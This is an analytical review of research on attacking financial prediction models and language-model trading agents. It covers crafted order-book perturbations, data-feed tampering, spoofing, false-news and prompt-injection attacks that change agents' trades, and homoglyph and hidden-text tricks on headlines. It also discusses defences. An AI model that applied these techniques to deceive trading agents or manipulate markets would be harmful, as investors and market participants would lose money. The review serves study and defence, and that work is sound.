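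| Ford, LSTM | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 |
| General Electric, plain network | 36.87% | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 |
| General Electric, LSTM | 35.65% | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia, plain network | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 |

For Ford stock, well-chosen orders worth about $24,000, or some 0.4% of the size on the order book, cut the plain network's accuracy to 7%. Random orders worth over 80 times as much barely affected it. The choice of orders therefore caused the damage, and a model that copes well with random noise can still be vulnerable to chosen orders.

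Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, so the same $100,000 covered about 560 shares instead of 11,000. Its trading volume was also about a fifth of Ford's. Goldblum and colleagues think that attackers could change the Nvidia average only in coarse steps, so the search had few useful changes to try.

These figures come from an attacker with impossible advantages. To make a correct forecast wrong, the attacker must know which forecasts are correct, and therefore where the price is going. The search also adjusts orders at the start of the minute using data from the end of it, and it needs the victim's model, which a trading firm would keep secret. Goldblum and colleagues say that such an attack poses no real security threat, and present it as a way to examine a model before using it.

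### One pattern of orders for many minutes

They then removed all three advantages. The attacker computes a single pattern of orders, called a universal perturbation, that pushes forecasts towards a chosen answer across many past minutes of trading. The pattern specifies when to place each order and how many price levels from the best price, so the attacker does not need to know future prices. The attacker builds the pattern on a substitute model and transfers it to the victim.

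The table shows the share of forecasts on Ford data that switched to the attacker's chosen answer. The researchers counted only forecasts that were correct before the attack and did not already match that answer.

| Victim | Pattern built on a linear model | Pattern built on a plain network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model | 9.5% | 11.90% |
| Plain network | 23.75% | 36.10% |
| LSTM | 31.21% | 40.46% |

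Two of these rates, 9.5% and 36.10%, are for patterns used against the type of model they were built on. The other four, including the highest, are for patterns transferred to a different type of model. The orders made up only about 1% of the size on the book. In one comparison, a penalty on size cut the orders from 3.8% of the book to 0.9%, while the number of forecasts fooled fell only from 157 to 123 out of 341.

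The LSTM's results illustrate how a weak attack can make a model seem more robust than it is. The LSTM seemed the hardest model to fool when the attacker used the LSTM's own gradients, but it was the easiest to fool with patterns built on other models. It probably resisted the first attack because its gradients gave the search poor directions, not because its forecasts were more stable.

The attack did less damage than the 40% rate suggests, because only some of the LSTM's forecasts were eligible for the count. The LSTM was right on 36.4% of Ford cases before the attack. If its correct answers were spread evenly over the three classes, about 24% of all cases were eligible, and the attack changed 40% of those, or roughly 10% of all forecasts. Goldblum and colleagues give no comparable rate for random orders, which might have changed some of these forecasts too.

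### Attacking more accurate models

The experiment's obvious weakness is that the models it attacked were barely better than guessing. The best reached 37.11% accuracy, while guessing among three classes gives 33.3%. Goldblum and colleagues reply that price prediction is hard, and that profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points. That is fair, but a model this close to guessing probably makes many of its correct forecasts by narrow margins, which are easy to overturn.

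In *How Robust are Limit Order Book Representations under Data Perturbation?*, Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021) at J.P. Morgan and Imperial College London tried a different attack on stronger models, using ten days of data on five Helsinki stocks. The attack exploits how models usually receive the order book, as a list of the ten best prices on each side that have any orders. If nobody is offering shares at $10.03, the list skips to the next price that has an offer. An attacker can fill such gaps with orders for a single share. Each one takes up a place on the list and pushes a real price off the far end. In the paper's illustration, ten one-share orders hid about half of the original price levels.

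This attack uses no gradients and no knowledge of the model. When the gaps were filled on both sides, the accuracy of DeepLOB, the best of the four models, fell from 77.2% to 47.5%. The accuracy of an LSTM fell from 70.4% to 57.9%, and that of a logistic regression from 52.9% to 49.3%.

DeepLOB's remaining accuracy is almost worthless, because under attack the model forecast "stationary" nearly every time, and the price stayed roughly where it was in 47% of the test cases. Such forecasts would probably stop a trading program from trading, but an attacker could not use them to make it buy. The weakness looks easy to repair, for instance by ignoring tiny orders or by giving the model a fixed range of prices that includes those with no orders. Still, Wu and colleagues show that fragility isn't limited to models that barely work.

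### Altering the data feed

An attacker who can change the data on its way to the victim does not need to place orders. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) imagined this attacker as a dishonest broker, a criminal who had broken into a broker's systems, or an intruder between the broker and a trading program. They argued that the order-book attack would suit only thinly traded stocks, because in a busy market the book might change completely before the attacker's orders arrived. Goldblum and colleagues had trouble with Nvidia partly because of its lower volume, so the range of suitable stocks may be narrow.

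The attack targeted three neural networks that used 25 minutes of prices to forecast whether a stock would be higher or lower five minutes later. Their forecasts were correct about two-thirds of the time. The attackers computed a universal perturbation from 120 samples, taken over three days in January 2018, and tested it on data from the following six weeks. The perturbation changed prices by 0.02% to 0.03%, or about 3.6 cents on a $141 share.

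With the altered data, the models forecast a rise in about 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the price of the stocks, but this includes cases in which they would have forecast a rise anyway. The attack flipped 40% to 44% of forecasts, compared with 16% to 18% for random changes of the same size. The share of forecast rises is about 50 points higher than the share of flipped forecasts, which is consistent with half of the forecasts having been rises before the attack. If so, the attack turned most forecasts of a fall into forecasts of a rise. This is a strong result, but saying that the attack fooled the models 90% of the time would overstate it by about a factor of two.

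The perturbation worked about as well on other models as on the one it was created with. Nehemya and colleagues attribute this to shared code for preparing the data, and warn that many amateur traders build on the same few open-source programs. Professional firms that write their own code would be less exposed.

The test treated each 25-minute window as a separate case. In a live feed the windows overlap, so a program that makes a forecast every minute uses each price 25 times, but the attacker can alter that price only once. A fixed pattern of alterations would therefore line up with the window for only one forecast in 25, unless the program downloads the whole window again each time. An attacker could still make money from one wrong forecast at a chosen moment, but would have much less than full control of the program.

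Defences gave mixed results, even though the defender knew the exact perturbation. One detector missed the altered data, and another caught more of it but raised many false alarms. Retraining the model on data that included 40% altered examples cut the share of forecasts predicting a rise from over 90% to around 70%, but accuracy on clean data dropped from almost 70% to just under 60%. The simplest defence was to buy data from several brokers and compare it. This costs money and is awkward at high speed, but it directly addresses tampering with the feed.

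*Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate research project at the University of Toronto, describes a newer experiment in steering the direction of a forecast. It attacked a neural network that forecasts 20 days of share prices from the previous 100. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could change each daily price by up to 2% of the stock's median price. One version of the attack doubled the average upward slope of the forecasts between their endpoints but raised the average error only from 2.15 to 2.26, so a firm that monitored only the error could easily miss it. A detector trained on the altered data classified it correctly only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. But the changes were about 80 times larger, relative to the price, than those of Nehemya and colleagues, and past daily prices are easy to check against another source.

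*INTARG* (2026) studies when to attack. Its attacker watches a live data stream through a limited buffer and alters only a few points, at moments when the model's forecast is confident and the damage would be large. The tests used electric power data, so they are weak evidence about markets, where prices react to what traders do.

### Attacks in simulated markets

Some researchers have attacked programs that decide what to buy and sell, rather than only forecast prices. Many of these programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward, here usually profit. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (Faghan, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) reports two effective attacks on such programs while they are in use. Ataiefard and Hemmati object, in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*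 (2023), that these attacks are infeasible on a real exchange because they change the victim's input directly and rely on historical data.

Their own attacker has to trade, and they tested it in ABIDES, a market simulator with many artificial traders. It faced one of three victims at a time, which were a basic program, a combination of three learning methods, and software from an industrial partner. The attacker was a reinforcement-learning program rewarded partly according to how much it changed the victim's decisions. Over 50 simulated trading days in each of three market set-ups, returns fell by an average of 88% for the basic program, 74% for the combination and 67% for the industrial software. Direct trades with the attacker accounted for only 10% to 18% of the victims' losses. The rest apparently came from the victims' responses to an unfamiliar order book.

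The attacker also lost money, an average of 17%, 26% and 40% against the three victims. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that it spent less than its victims lost, but the figures seem to be percentages of different amounts. The victim's loss is a share of the profit it would have made, while the attacker's is a share of its starting budget, which was the same size as the victim's. If the industrial software would have earned 2% in a day, losing 67% of that profit would cost it about 1.3% of its budget, while the attacker would have lost 40% of its own.

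Unlike a real attacker, this one also received the victim's decision at every step and practised against that same victim. The researchers say many trading platforms make decisions public, but on an ordinary exchange other traders see orders without knowing whose program sent them.

*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) describes a simpler simulation in which the attacker needed less knowledge. The victim was a market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell and adjusts its prices when one side of the order book is heavier. The attacker could not see the market maker's strategy, so it trained a substitute model on the public order book to predict the next price move, then used that model's gradients to choose small orders.

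The gap between feature space and problem space made this attack harder to carry out. The computed perturbation might require a smaller quantity at some price, but a trader can't remove other people's orders. Miot's attacker instead placed an order on the opposite side, and ignored the parts of the perturbation that concerned prices. Across a million rounds of trading in each set-up, the market maker's median profit fell to 92% of its normal level with the attacker present and to 95% with a trader placing random orders. The attacker lost an average of about 50,000 in the simulation's currency, and ordinary investors benefited most, as their losses shrank.

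That result is much less dramatic than a 29-point loss of accuracy, and it is probably closer to what an outsider could expect. The substitute model was imperfect, the orders only approximated the computed attack, and the other traders kept trading. However, the attacker used a simple one-step method and did not try to make a profit, so a better attacker might do more.

### From the experiments to a real exchange

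None of these attacks took place on a real exchange, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the Ford experiment against a trading firm's own model. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, still lists robustness in changing, real-time financial systems as an open question.

Real firms also have private inputs and rules. Besides the order book for one stock, a model may use prices of related stocks, the firm's own holdings or news. A substitute built from public data will then have different inputs from the target. The transfers among Ford models did not test this difference, since all of those models received the same average. A wrong forecast may also have no effect on trading, because separate rules on costs, risk and timing determine whether the firm trades.

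The effect of other traders' reactions is harder to judge. In the experiment by Goldblum and colleagues, the market data is historical, so other traders never react to the attacker's orders. On a live exchange, they might fill the orders, which would raise the cost well above $1, or respond in ways that spoil the pattern. But their reactions can also help the attacker, because a price that starts to move may draw in more traders.

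Fabre and Challet trained a small neural network on orders for the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether on the Coinbase exchange to predict price moves over the next second. They then added hypothetical orders to its input. Large buy orders near the best price raised the predicted price, and large sell orders lowered it. The effect was strongest for orders of $50,000 or more within a few hundredths of a percent of the best price. Orders for bitcoin also affected the predicted price of ether. However, the researchers averaged the effect of each combination of order size and distance from the best price over only ten moments. The network may also have learned only that large orders tend to come before price moves, even if they don't cause them.

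They also calculated whether each real order would have helped a trader who wanted to sell or buy a small amount on the other side. An order close to the best price moves the market more, but someone is more likely to trade with it, which would leave the spoofer with a large unwanted position. Of 8.6 million large orders for bitcoin over four days in December 2024, 31% "could spoof the market", meaning that, according to the model, placing them would have given a would-be spoofer an expected gain. The figure is not an estimate of how many orders were actually spoofing. The orders that met this test were almost never at the best price and were, on average, farther from it than other large orders.

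The best reply Goldblum and colleagues have to their critics is that their computed attack resembles spoofing, in which traders place orders to mislead other traders. Spoofing was practiced long before such attacks were computed, and the paper describes spoofers' orders as simple adversarial perturbations made by hand. The paper's search was given no information about spoofing, yet it placed many of its orders at the outer edges of the order book, much as spoofers do. If the computed attack resembles a method that works on real traders, it is less likely to be an artifact of the experiment.

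Some of the resemblance may come from the formula for the size-weighted average, which gives distant orders the most leverage. Any search for cheap ways to move the average would therefore tend to put orders far out. In Fabre and Challet's network, by contrast, an order's influence generally fades as its distance grows. The computed patterns work by creating an artificial peak or dip in the average, from which the model forecasts a return to normal. A firm could remove much of this weakness by giving distant orders less weight.

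Programs that discover spoofing without this formula provide better evidence. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning trader in the ABIDES market simulator that learned to spoof with profit as its only goal, provided that it could place and cancel limit orders. This simulated result suggests that misleading orders can be profitable as well as lower a model's accuracy.

Spoofing is illegal in the United States under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and exchanges and regulators watch for it. Unlike traders, an exchange can see which account placed each order, which makes spoofing easier to detect. Goldblum and colleagues warn that computed orders may be harder to detect than a human spoofer's because they can be small and scattered. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), spoofing in a simulation by Wang and Wellman could adapt to evade better and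 better detectors but became less effective as it did so. Surveillance is weaker on cryptocurrency exchanges, where Fabre and Challet expect spoofing to be much more common than on regulated stock markets.

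## Experiments on language-model trading agents

An attacker who wants to mislead a price-forecasting model needs money to place orders or access to the data feed. A trading program that reads the news is easier to reach, because anyone can publish text. Since late 2025, several research teams have tested attacks on trading agents, which use a language model to read market data and news and help decide what to buy and sell. Some retail brokers already let customers connect such agents to their accounts.

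### From a headline to an order

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, describe one of the simplest designs, about 130 lines of code around GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024. For each stock, it makes one decision per trading day:

1. The program downloads recent daily prices and trading volumes and computes standard indicators from them, such as moving averages.
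2. It puts these figures into a prompt, together with the agent's current holdings, its available money and a batch of news and social media text.
3. The prompt tells the model to follow price trends, to hold one position at a time and to treat the news as evidence.
4. The model answers in a fixed format with an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and the prices at which to close the position later.
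5. Ordinary code turns the answer into an order.

Other systems divide the work among several agents. *TradingAgents* (2024) imitates a trading firm with seven roles: four kinds of analyst, a researcher, a trader and a risk manager. In a third design, the language model only scores headlines as good or bad news, and a formula combines the scores with a price forecast.

Prompt injection and false news affect a language-model trading agent differently. An injected command to ignore the trading rules contradicts the agent's prompt, which gives the model a reason to disregard it. A false report that a chief executive has been arrested does not conflict with the prompt, and an agent that sells the shares in response is acting on news as its owner asked. A filter that looks for commands will also miss the report. Checking the report's source would help, but few systems seem to do so. Wang and Saxena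 say their earlier review of 15 academic trading systems, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), found none that both verified the origin of a news item and compared it with other outlets' coverage.

### An attacker who can only post

The attacker in Wang and Saxena's main experiment can only post text on public channels that the agent's software collects. This attacker does not know the model or the prompt, never sees the agent's answers and has no money to trade with. The attacker also can't break into a news agency, as hackers did in 2013 when they posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account. The researchers wrote their false items once and did not tune them against the agent.

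They tested the items on 15 US stocks, including Apple, Tesla and Exxon Mobil, in about 10,000 trading decisions overall. Let *m* be the market data for a stock, *x* the ordinary news and *A* the text that the attacker adds. The agent's undisturbed decision is π(*m*, *x*). Over *R* repeated runs, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of runs in which the added text changes that decision:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbb{1}\big[\pi^{(r)}(m,\, x \oplus A) \neq \pi(m, x)\big]$$

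The symbol ⊕ means that the attacker's text is added to the ordinary news. The bracket equals 1 if the agent's decision changes and 0 otherwise. Any change in the action or the number of shares counts, in either direction. Because language models can give different answers to the same question, the researchers also ran the agent 150 times without adding any text, and its decision never changed.

The table shows the main results, from 3,750 runs with false information and 3,000 with injected instructions.

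| Text added to the news | Decisions changed |
| --- | --- |
| **False information, average** | **61.7%** |
| One concrete false report | 79.1% |
| A panel of made-up technical indicators | 64.8% |
| The same conclusion from several apparent sources | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claims about market mood | 50.7% |
| **Injected instructions, average** | **13.8%** |
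| Claims of authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| Commands to replace its instructions | 16.9% |
| Attempts to get round its trading rules | 8.9% |
| Attempts to misuse its tools | 6.7% |

Even the weakest kind of false information changed more than twice as many decisions as the most effective kind of instruction. This remains true after small adjustments to the categories. Leaving out the row for tool misuse, because the agent has no tools to misuse, raises the average for instructions to 16.2%. Leaving out the one-sided selections of evidence, because they also instructed the model to decide on that evidence alone, raises the average for false information to 64%.

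A larger doubt is that the instructions may not have been a fair test of prompt injection. They came from well-known families of attack, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, and nobody had optimised them. Gray Swan's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 showed that success rates can rise considerably when the attacker trains for longer. The lies used in the experiment were also crude, so a practised attacker might do much better with either lies or instructions.

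Two false reports of about 30 words each worked in all ten runs on each of the 15 stocks. One said the chief executive had been arrested, and the other said the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Neither named the company, but the result was the same when Wang and Saxena added the name. Repeated runs on one stock give nearly the same answer, so Wang and Saxena treat the sample as 15 stocks rather than 150 runs. On that basis, the true success rate could plausibly be from 78% to 100%.

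They then changed the wording of the arrest report. Removing either the source it cited or the words that marked it as urgent lowered the success rate from 100% to 0%, though the claim itself stayed the same. Adding doubt, such as calling the report unconfirmed, cut success by 60% to 80%, while length made little difference. They conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility and not to evidence. This finding is important if it holds, but they tested the wording of each report on a single stock, with five runs per version. Giving less weight to an unsourced claim is also sensible, although an attacker who invents an arrest can just as easily invent a source.

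### When the agent was easiest to fool

The attacks' success depended heavily on what the agent had planned to do. Made-up indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12% when it had planned to buy, because the real indicators in the prompt already supported the purchase and the made-up ones rarely outweighed them. Concrete false reports changed 69% of planned holds and every planned purchase. Success also varied by stock, with averages ranging from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, although the agent had planned to hold in both cases.

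In another test, Wang and Saxena used 22 short reports of specific kinds of event, such as a merger or a change in inflation. These changed 543 of 990 decisions, or 55%. False news about regulators and courts worked most often, at 67%, and general talk about a stock's prospects worked least often, at 26%. In 87% of the successful cases, the agent made the trade the report was meant to cause. In most of the rest, bad news made it cancel a planned purchase, which would probably suit the attacker as well.

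A false report of high earnings changed 71% of the agent's decisions, while a false report of low earnings changed 22%. The lower figure is weak evidence that the agent discounted bad news, because an agent that owns no shares and plans to buy none often has no reason to change its decision when the news is bad.

### Larger models, labels and cautious settings

Wang and Saxena replayed five of their strongest attacks on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs for each combination. One of the models, GPT-5, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

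| Model | All five attacks | Two false reports | Market mood | Made-up indicators | Apparent agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

GPT-4o acted on the false reports nearly every time but resisted the false indicators and the apparent agreement, probably because those two contradicted real figures in its prompt, whereas a report of an arrest did not.

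The success rate of false reports, the most dangerous attack, fell by more than half with GPT-5, but the researchers conclude from the attacks' average success rate of 45% that reasoning is no defence. The false reports changed none of GPT-5's decisions on the two stocks where it had no position, but between a third and all of its decisions on the other three. Its poor result on made-up indicators is based on only 15 runs. Some of its changed decisions may also be due to chance, because its randomness setting cannot be changed and the researchers had to take the majority of three ordinary runs as its decision without an attack.

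In most of these tests, the false item came at the end of the news and was labeled as adversarial. A real attacker would not label it, so the researchers also placed 12 strong false items at the top of the feed as ordinary headlines.

| Model | Labelled, at the end | Unlabelled, at the top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
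| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have seemed immune if it had been tested only with labelled items. The change of position may explain part of the difference, since the test changed the label and the position together. Wang and Saxena did not repeat the injected instructions in an unlabelled feed, so how much their effect there differs from that of lies is unknown.

More cautious trading settings lowered the attacks' average success rate, from 70% on the agent's aggressive setting to 55% on medium and 28% on conservative. The conservative setting stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent had planned to hold, but attacks on Tesla and Amazon, which it had planned to buy, still succeeded 70% of the time. No attacks were recorded as successful when the agent already owned the shares, but this was an artefact of the scoring. The agent planned to sell any shares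 it owned, and a sale that goes ahead as planned doesn't count as a change.

### Three ways of combining agents

Splitting the decision among several agents reduced the attacks' effect the most, but only in some arrangements. Wang and Saxena ran five attacks, one of each kind, on eight stocks. A single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs.

- In the star arrangement, three analysts report to an aggregator, which passes a combined assessment to the trader. Success fell to 9%.
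- In the linear arrangement, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader. Success fell to 28.5%.
- In the debate arrangement, three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion. Success was 74.5%, almost the same as for a single agent.

The false claim remained in the analysts' output in every run. In the star arrangement, the trader received it as one hedged point in a summary and usually did nothing. In the debate arrangement, the analysts repeated it to each other until it looked like a consensus.

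A group of agents that seldom trades would look robust by this measure, so the researchers also scored each arrangement against its own undisturbed decisions. The rates rose to 9.5%, 31% and 83.5%. This rules out a large error of that kind, but the check is weak because only one of the eight stocks led to a trade under ordinary conditions. A more useful test would give the star arrangement a true report of an arrest. If hedging makes the trader ignore a false report, it may also make it ignore a true one, and the owner would lose the benefit of an agent that reads the news.

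### How far these results carry

Wang and Saxena used GPT-4o-mini for most runs and justify the choice by its cost and speed, arguing that news loses its trading value within minutes. Cost is a good reason, but speed is a weaker one because their agent made one decision a day from daily prices and would have had hours to consult a slower model or a second source. All six models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are less capable than the strongest models of December 2026.

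The agent also saw no genuine reports that contradicted the false items, such as one that the executive was free and at work. The attack still succeeded in every run when the researchers added up to 240 other headlines, but those were general market commentary recycled from a pool of 12. A company would probably deny such a story within hours, and the researchers did not test what the agent would do after reading both the story and the denial.

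A single false news item had little effect on the agent's account. In a simulation on past prices, the agent traded six stocks over two months with $10,000 of its own and $10,000 of borrowed money. One item of false good news left the account $30 better off on average, and one item of false bad news left it $125 better off. Repeating the attack throughout the period had larger effects but did not reliably lose the agent money. A campaign of false good news raised the final balance by an average of $1,309, mainly because shares in the chipmaker Micron happened to rise, while a campaign of false bad news lowered it by $309.

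The good-news campaign did make the account riskier. The account's largest fall from a peak grew by about eight percentage points, as each false news item led the agent to buy about $16,000 of stock. The attacker effectively chose the trades, but whether they made money depended on the market. To profit, an attacker would need to trade against the agent or ahead of it, which takes capital that the attacker in this threat model does not have.

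### Headlines altered where people can't see it

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, studied an attacker who changes genuine headlines in ways a human reader would not notice. This takes more access than posting. The attacker might be a dishonest editor, for example, or an intruder between the publisher and the trading system. (Apruzzese also led the work arguing that real attackers don't compute gradients, and these attacks indeed need none.)

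The target was a system of the third design, trading ten large US stocks. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, gave each headline a score from −1 to +1. The system averaged the scores over seven days and combined them with a price forecast:

$$\text{signal} = w_p \times \text{forecast price change} + w_n \times \text{average news score}$$

The weights *w* set how much each part counts, and the system bought or sold when the signal passed a threshold. In a simulation of the 14 months to April 2025, it returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version without the news.

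One attack replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters. The system failed to match 99% of the altered headlines to the right stock and so missed the news. The other attack added negative words that a web page does not display but a program still reads, which reversed the score of about two-thirds of headlines. On 1 August 2024, it moved the average score of nine Nvidia headlines from about +0.5 to −0.9. Spread over seven days, that change lowers the news score by about 0.2 on each day.

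The researchers simulated an attack on each stock for each day separately. Altering one stock's headlines on one day reduced the 14-month return by an average of 3.7 percentage points with the look-alike letters and 3.2 with the hidden words. The figure most often quoted from this work is a loss of up to 17.7 points a year. That loss was over 14 months, not a year, and was the worst single case, an attack on Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. An attack on Nvidia headlines the next day raised the return by 4.6 points. If missing one day's news about one of ten stocks reduced the return by 3.7 points on average, the simulated system must have been very sensitive to small disturbances, whether or not an attacker caused them.

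Cleaning the text is a partial fix for these attacks. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a short program that turns look-alike letters back into ordinary ones. It stopped every attack of that kind they tested, though an attacker could use other symbols. Three of the four popular web-collection tools they examined left hidden text in place, and none corrected the letters. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also performed well under attack without this cleaning. Its ability to match headlines to stocks fell only from 97% to 88%, and the attacks changed returns by half a point on average. Without attacks, however, the system earned less with o3 than with FinBERT. Cleaning the text would not stop the false reports in Wang and Saxena's experiment, because they contain nothing hidden.

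### Attackers with more access

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler lies and a better-informed attacker. Its software makes small edits to real news, such as changing a figure or the stated cause of a price move, and rewrites the result if a detector flags it. It also learns from the agent's reactions which edits work. The attacker could also add text to the agent's own prompt to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which someone posting online could not do. Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading in 2023, the attack changed 16 of the agent's 60 decisions (26.67%) with this prompt access and 14 without it.

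The agent's return fell only slightly, from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three comparison methods changed fewer decisions and raised the return, in one case to 52.73%, because Bitcoin's price happened to move in a way that made those mistakes profitable. As a defence, Liu and colleagues gave the agent a summary of recent prices and of what had followed similar periods in the past, which reduced the number of changed decisions to 11.

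In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) mostly tested attackers who had access to the inside of the system. They ran agents for one simulated month with $5,000 and no trading costs. One agent, which chose its own tools, earned 7.81% without a news feed, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% when the researchers replaced the news with invented stories. Another agent, which followed fixed steps, earned 5.83% with the invented stories. Yan and colleagues say this was close to its normal result, but in their other tests it earned only about 1% without an attack, so it is hard to tell how well it resisted the false news.

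The largest loss came from false account records. The fixed-step agent kept reading that it still owned shares it had already sold, so it went on selling, built up a large bet on falling prices while the market rose, and lost 61% of its money. The same kind of tampering made the other agent read that it owned nothing, so it kept buying in the rising market, and its return improved from 7.81% to 9.83%. These results concern the protection of account records, and an attacker who could only publish news could not produce them.

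### Where false news had no advantage

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) found results that fit poorly with the large gap between lies and commands. They tested a chain of GPT-4.1 agents (analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager) that traded Bitcoin and four large US stocks. The prices came from January to March 2026, after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised them. One attacker could plant content on the web, and a second could also tamper with an agent's prompt.

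False news articles succeeded in 19% to 22% of attempts, depending on whether the attacker wanted the agents to buy or to sell. Instructions hidden in social media posts succeeded in 24% to 30%. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance, but false news clearly had no fourfold advantage.

The success rate for false news is lower partly because Na and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the decision to the exact one the attacker wanted, whereas Wang and Saxena counted any change. The false articles also made up only a tenth of the news and reached only one of four analysts. Raising their share to 80% increased the success rate for buying only from 19% to 31%, so much of the resistance probably came from the unaffected analysts and the later agents. Instructions may have succeeded more often because they fit the task better, pushing for a particular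 trade instead of telling the model to forget its rules. As some evidence from outside the laboratory, the paper cites a March 2025 incident in which fraudulent prompts reportedly led a trading agent to send away 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency.

An attacker who could insert text into the risk manager's input got the desired decision in more than 95% of attempts, because that agent made the final choice. But the typical successful attack of this kind did not change the value of a $100,000 portfolio. The simulated account could not bet on falling prices, so a forced decision to sell had no effect when the account held nothing to sell.

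The study also complicates the case for the star arrangement. Of the four designs that Na and colleagues compared, attacks succeeded most often, on average, against the most similar one, in which analysts report to a single decision-maker, although that average includes attacks on an analyst's own prompt. When three analysts voted, false news meant to cause a sale succeeded 0.7% of the time, while false news meant to cause a purchase succeeded 44.2% of the time. Purchases were easier to cause because on many days at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so the attacker needed to win over only one more. Under a sustained attack with false news, the voting design's lead over holding the same assets fell from 12.3 percentage points to 0.3, a much greater financial effect than any single changed decision had.

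Every combination of agents in that comparison did better than one agent alone. For GPT-4.1, attacks meant to cause a purchase succeeded 70% of the time against a single agent and 29% to 48% of the time against the four combinations. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) found a similar effect with harmless-looking but misleading social media posts. As the share of such posts grew, the output of the analyst agent that processed them became more pessimistic, but two coordinating agents that also received input from other analysts partly offset this pessimism before it reached the final decision.

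An owner who suspected such an attack would often struggle to confirm it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of these agents, found that studies generally control what information is available to an agent on each date but do not record which items it used in a particular decision or where they came from. The survey names one system, NextFund, that logs the steps from evidence to trade.

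## What deceived traders do to a market: past cases, simulations and official warnings

A false story that fools one trading agent mostly hurts the agent's owner. Another trader takes the other side of the order, and the price hardly moves. The story moves the market only if the orders it triggers are large compared with what other traders will absorb at that moment. One very large trader can cause this, and so can thousands of small ones reacting to the same thing at once. It is more likely when the firms that usually take the other side have reduced or stopped their trading.

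### Past cases

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) puts the value briefly erased at nearly $1 trillion and attributes the crash to algorithms that shared similar rules. A joint report published in September 2010 by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, gives a more specific account. A fund company's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed firms bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Futures stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading in them for five seconds.

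Automation was central to that crash, but nobody had to deceive the selling program. In 2015, however, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing the same futures on that day and many others. His software kept large sell orders a few price levels above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they looked like heavy supply but rarely traded. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. His plea does not establish that he caused the crash, and by the regulators' own account he switched the software off shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

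The clearest case of a lie moving a whole market is from 23 April 2013, when a group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. That was less than 1% of the index's value, and prices recovered within minutes once the agency and the White House denied the story. People who sold at the bottom lost money, but most of the $136 billion was a loss only on paper.

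The tweet deceived both people and programs that traded on news, in unknown proportions. Wang and Saxena know of no published estimate of how many programs were involved. They argue that a repeat would need thin trading, such as before the market opens, and no time for people to intervene. However, the 2013 fall happened in the middle of an ordinary trading day.

In the third case, from April 2023, the victims were all programs. Trades waiting to go through on the Ethereum blockchain are often visible to everyone for a few seconds. Some trading bots look for a large pending purchase, buy the same token first and sell it once the purchase has pushed up the price. The bots send their orders as a sealed package through software called a relay, which is supposed to keep the contents hidden until the computer publishing the next block of trades has committed to it. US prosecutors allege that two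 brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, turned this against the bots:

1. They posted purchases of thinly traded tokens as bait, and the bots prepared to buy about $25 million of those tokens first.
2. They used a false signature to make the relay reveal the bots' package early.
3. They replaced the bait with their own sales, so the bots bought the tokens from them and had nobody to sell to.

The exchange itself took about 12 seconds. The defence argued that it was a legitimate trading strategy against bots that were themselves exploiting other users. A New York jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025. The bait worked because the bots were built to follow fixed rules. But the brothers also needed a flaw in the relay, and the loss fell on a few bot owners without spreading to the wider market.

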